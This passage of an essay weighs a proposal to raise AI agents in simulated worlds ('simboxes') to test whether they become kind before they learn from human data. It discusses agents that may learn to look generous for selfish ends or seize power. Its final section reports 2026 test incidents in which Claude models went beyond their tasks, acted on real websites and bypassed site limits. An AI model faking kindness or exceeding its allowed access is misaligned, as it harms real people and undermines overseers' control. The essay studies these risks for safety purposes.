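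Restrictions that barely reduce an AI's usefulness can spread even among competitors, as Moonshot's decision to filter hacking material from an open-weight model suggests. If simbox tests identified a design that was both capable and reliably kind, other companies could also adopt it without repeating the tests, and they would have a commercial reason to do so if it worked as well as their own. Probably only laws or an agreement among governments would make competitors keep to a restriction that makes AI much less useful.

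So the general argument is fairly good for narrow restrictions and weak for broad ones. A developer can withhold a small body of dangerous facts, keep a useful product and lose little to competitors, though users may be able to reintroduce those facts. Withholding most human knowledge would remove most of what makes today's AI valuable, and the AI might still be able to learn that knowledge later.

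### Whether good behaviour would carry over

An agent that shares its bread in a simulated village might still manipulate a stock market, because it has never had the chance to do so. Researchers would have to infer how it would behave in our world from how it behaved in a very different one. If its good behavior failed to carry over, as the XLand agent's abilities did in the pit, it could do a great deal of damage.

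Cannell's view of learning makes the inference harder. He believes that an AI's data largely determine the kind of mind it develops, and that controlling its information environment is developers' best way to reduce risk. An AI that learned from the internet would then be a very different mind from the one the judges evaluated, which grew up among wizards, even if both had the same design.

Cannell would presumably reply that the important part of the design works in any environment. An agent starts out seeking power and knowledge for itself, because this is a good way to learn. It gradually learns to predict what others want, and the design then connects these predictions to the agent's own goals, so that it comes to want the same things. If this mechanism made agents altruistic in hundreds of different worlds, among different companions, we would have reason to expect it to work in ours.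 But no one has built such a mechanism for a general AI, and Cannell expects the move from selfishness to altruism to be difficult to time. The agent's learning could be stunted if it changed too early, or it could become powerful while still selfish if the change came too late.

Kind behaviour can also have selfish motives. In a village, people who look generous find friends and allies, so an agent may learn to look generous. The sympathetic reviewer expected human-like training to produce both real altruism and this kind of display. Researchers could look for the difference in the agent's private choices, or in its thoughts if they could read them reliably. Simple rules for judging behaviour may also mislead. Cannell points out that an agent might seize power to stop a worse one from getting it, so he cares most about what the winner does afterwards.

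### Learning human values without humans

Someone who has grown up among people knows that a friend who says "don't bother coming to the hospital" may want a visit. An AI raised in a simulated society would learn what its neighbours want, but those neighbours might have no childhoods, hospitals or bodies like ours. Cannell thinks that any intelligent agent raised among others will learn to model their goals, so he does not consider this the hard part of alignment. He may be right about the general ability, but the AI would still have to learn the particular things people value from contact with them or from their writing.

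Cannell suggests that an AI could need to know less if it aimed at other people's *empowerment*, their future ability to achieve whatever goals they turn out to have. An AI with this aim could help a patient walk again without knowing where she wanted to go. The idea is attractive, but people sometimes want fewer options, as when they marry, take religious vows, or ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. An AI that kept reopening these choices would empower them against their will.

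The studies of deprived children give a reason for caution, because the Romanian adoptees' difficulties with social distance outlasted many of their cognitive delays. If children need early company for their social instincts to develop properly, an AI might also become clever without developing the right concern for others. But an AI might just as well have no such instincts to go wrong. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find the instincts that help make children kind, and Cannell hopes to find a substitute in simulation.

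*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests, more hopefully, that an AI could behave safely even if its motives were quite unlike ours. Image-recognition programs, for instance, make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. The essay also argues that if strange motives underlie the fairly good behaviour of existing AI, they might also lead to good behaviour in more powerful systems. This argument is only limited help to the simbox, because today's best-behaved AI systems have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people owe one another. Their behaviour is therefore little evidence of how an AI that has never read any of it would behave.

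The last step of Cannell's plan could supply the missing contact with humans, since the final AI learns from human culture. It would be reasonable to use the simbox to find a design that cares about others, and then have the AI learn who those others are from our world. But the AI would then learn its most important lessons after the contained tests had finished.

### Harm to the agents

A good test of altruism needs agents that can lose something. The inhabitants of a simbox would face hunger, war and death, and researchers might run their history thousands of times with small changes. If the agents are as general as humans, they may be able to suffer. The researchers would then be deliberately raising them in hardship and ignorance to see how they turn out, which no one is allowed to do to a child.

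Cannell takes this seriously, though he gives more weight to the danger of losing control of AI. He suggests removing or faking pain where possible, and saving a copy of every agent that might matter morally so that people could revive it later in better conditions. He estimates that one mind would take up 10 terabytes, which costs about $100 a year to store in the cloud. He expects computers to eventually run a mind on 10 watts, roughly what a brain uses, for about $10 of electricity a year. Running 100 billion such minds would then cost about $1 trillion a year.

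The estimate depends on computers becoming about as efficient as brains, which may take a long time. A promise of revival also depends on later people keeping it, and the company that made it could go bankrupt first. Even if the promise is kept, a pleasant second life does not obviously justify giving someone a miserable first one. Researchers could reduce the problem by starting with simple agents and avoiding severe hardship, but the more they protect the agents, the less they learn about how agents behave when much is at stake.

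Kumar and Garrabrant note that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Their approach aims for an AI that doesn't model people, which makes it less likely to create such beings by accident, whereas a simbox would create them on purpose.

### Current practice

The companies with the most capable models do almost the opposite of what Cannell recommended. They train the models on web text from the beginning, then give them tools to search the internet, run programs and use websites. The models learn about computers, people and AI testing long before anyone knows how they will behave. Developers make some exceptions, such as filtering data and using closed test environments.

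In 2026, several incidents led testers to restrict internet access. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately left the internet available, as was its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in such tests.

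Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models were told in their test instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Unlike a simbox agent, which would believe that its simulated world was real, these models had reason to believe that the real world was a simulation. This is arguably worse, because an AI may be less careful if it thinks nobody can get hurt. The incidents also show that an engineering mistake can connect a supposedly closed world to the real one.

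Problems occurred outside hacking tests too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and less serious than those of the earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

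The suspension limits what Claude can act on during a test, but not what it has already learned from the web, so the model's capability is unchanged. The suspension also makes the tests less realistic. Customers use Claude with live websites, and a test on copies may miss mistakes that happen only on real ones. Anthropic can improve the copies, but Claude has already learned what the real web looks like.
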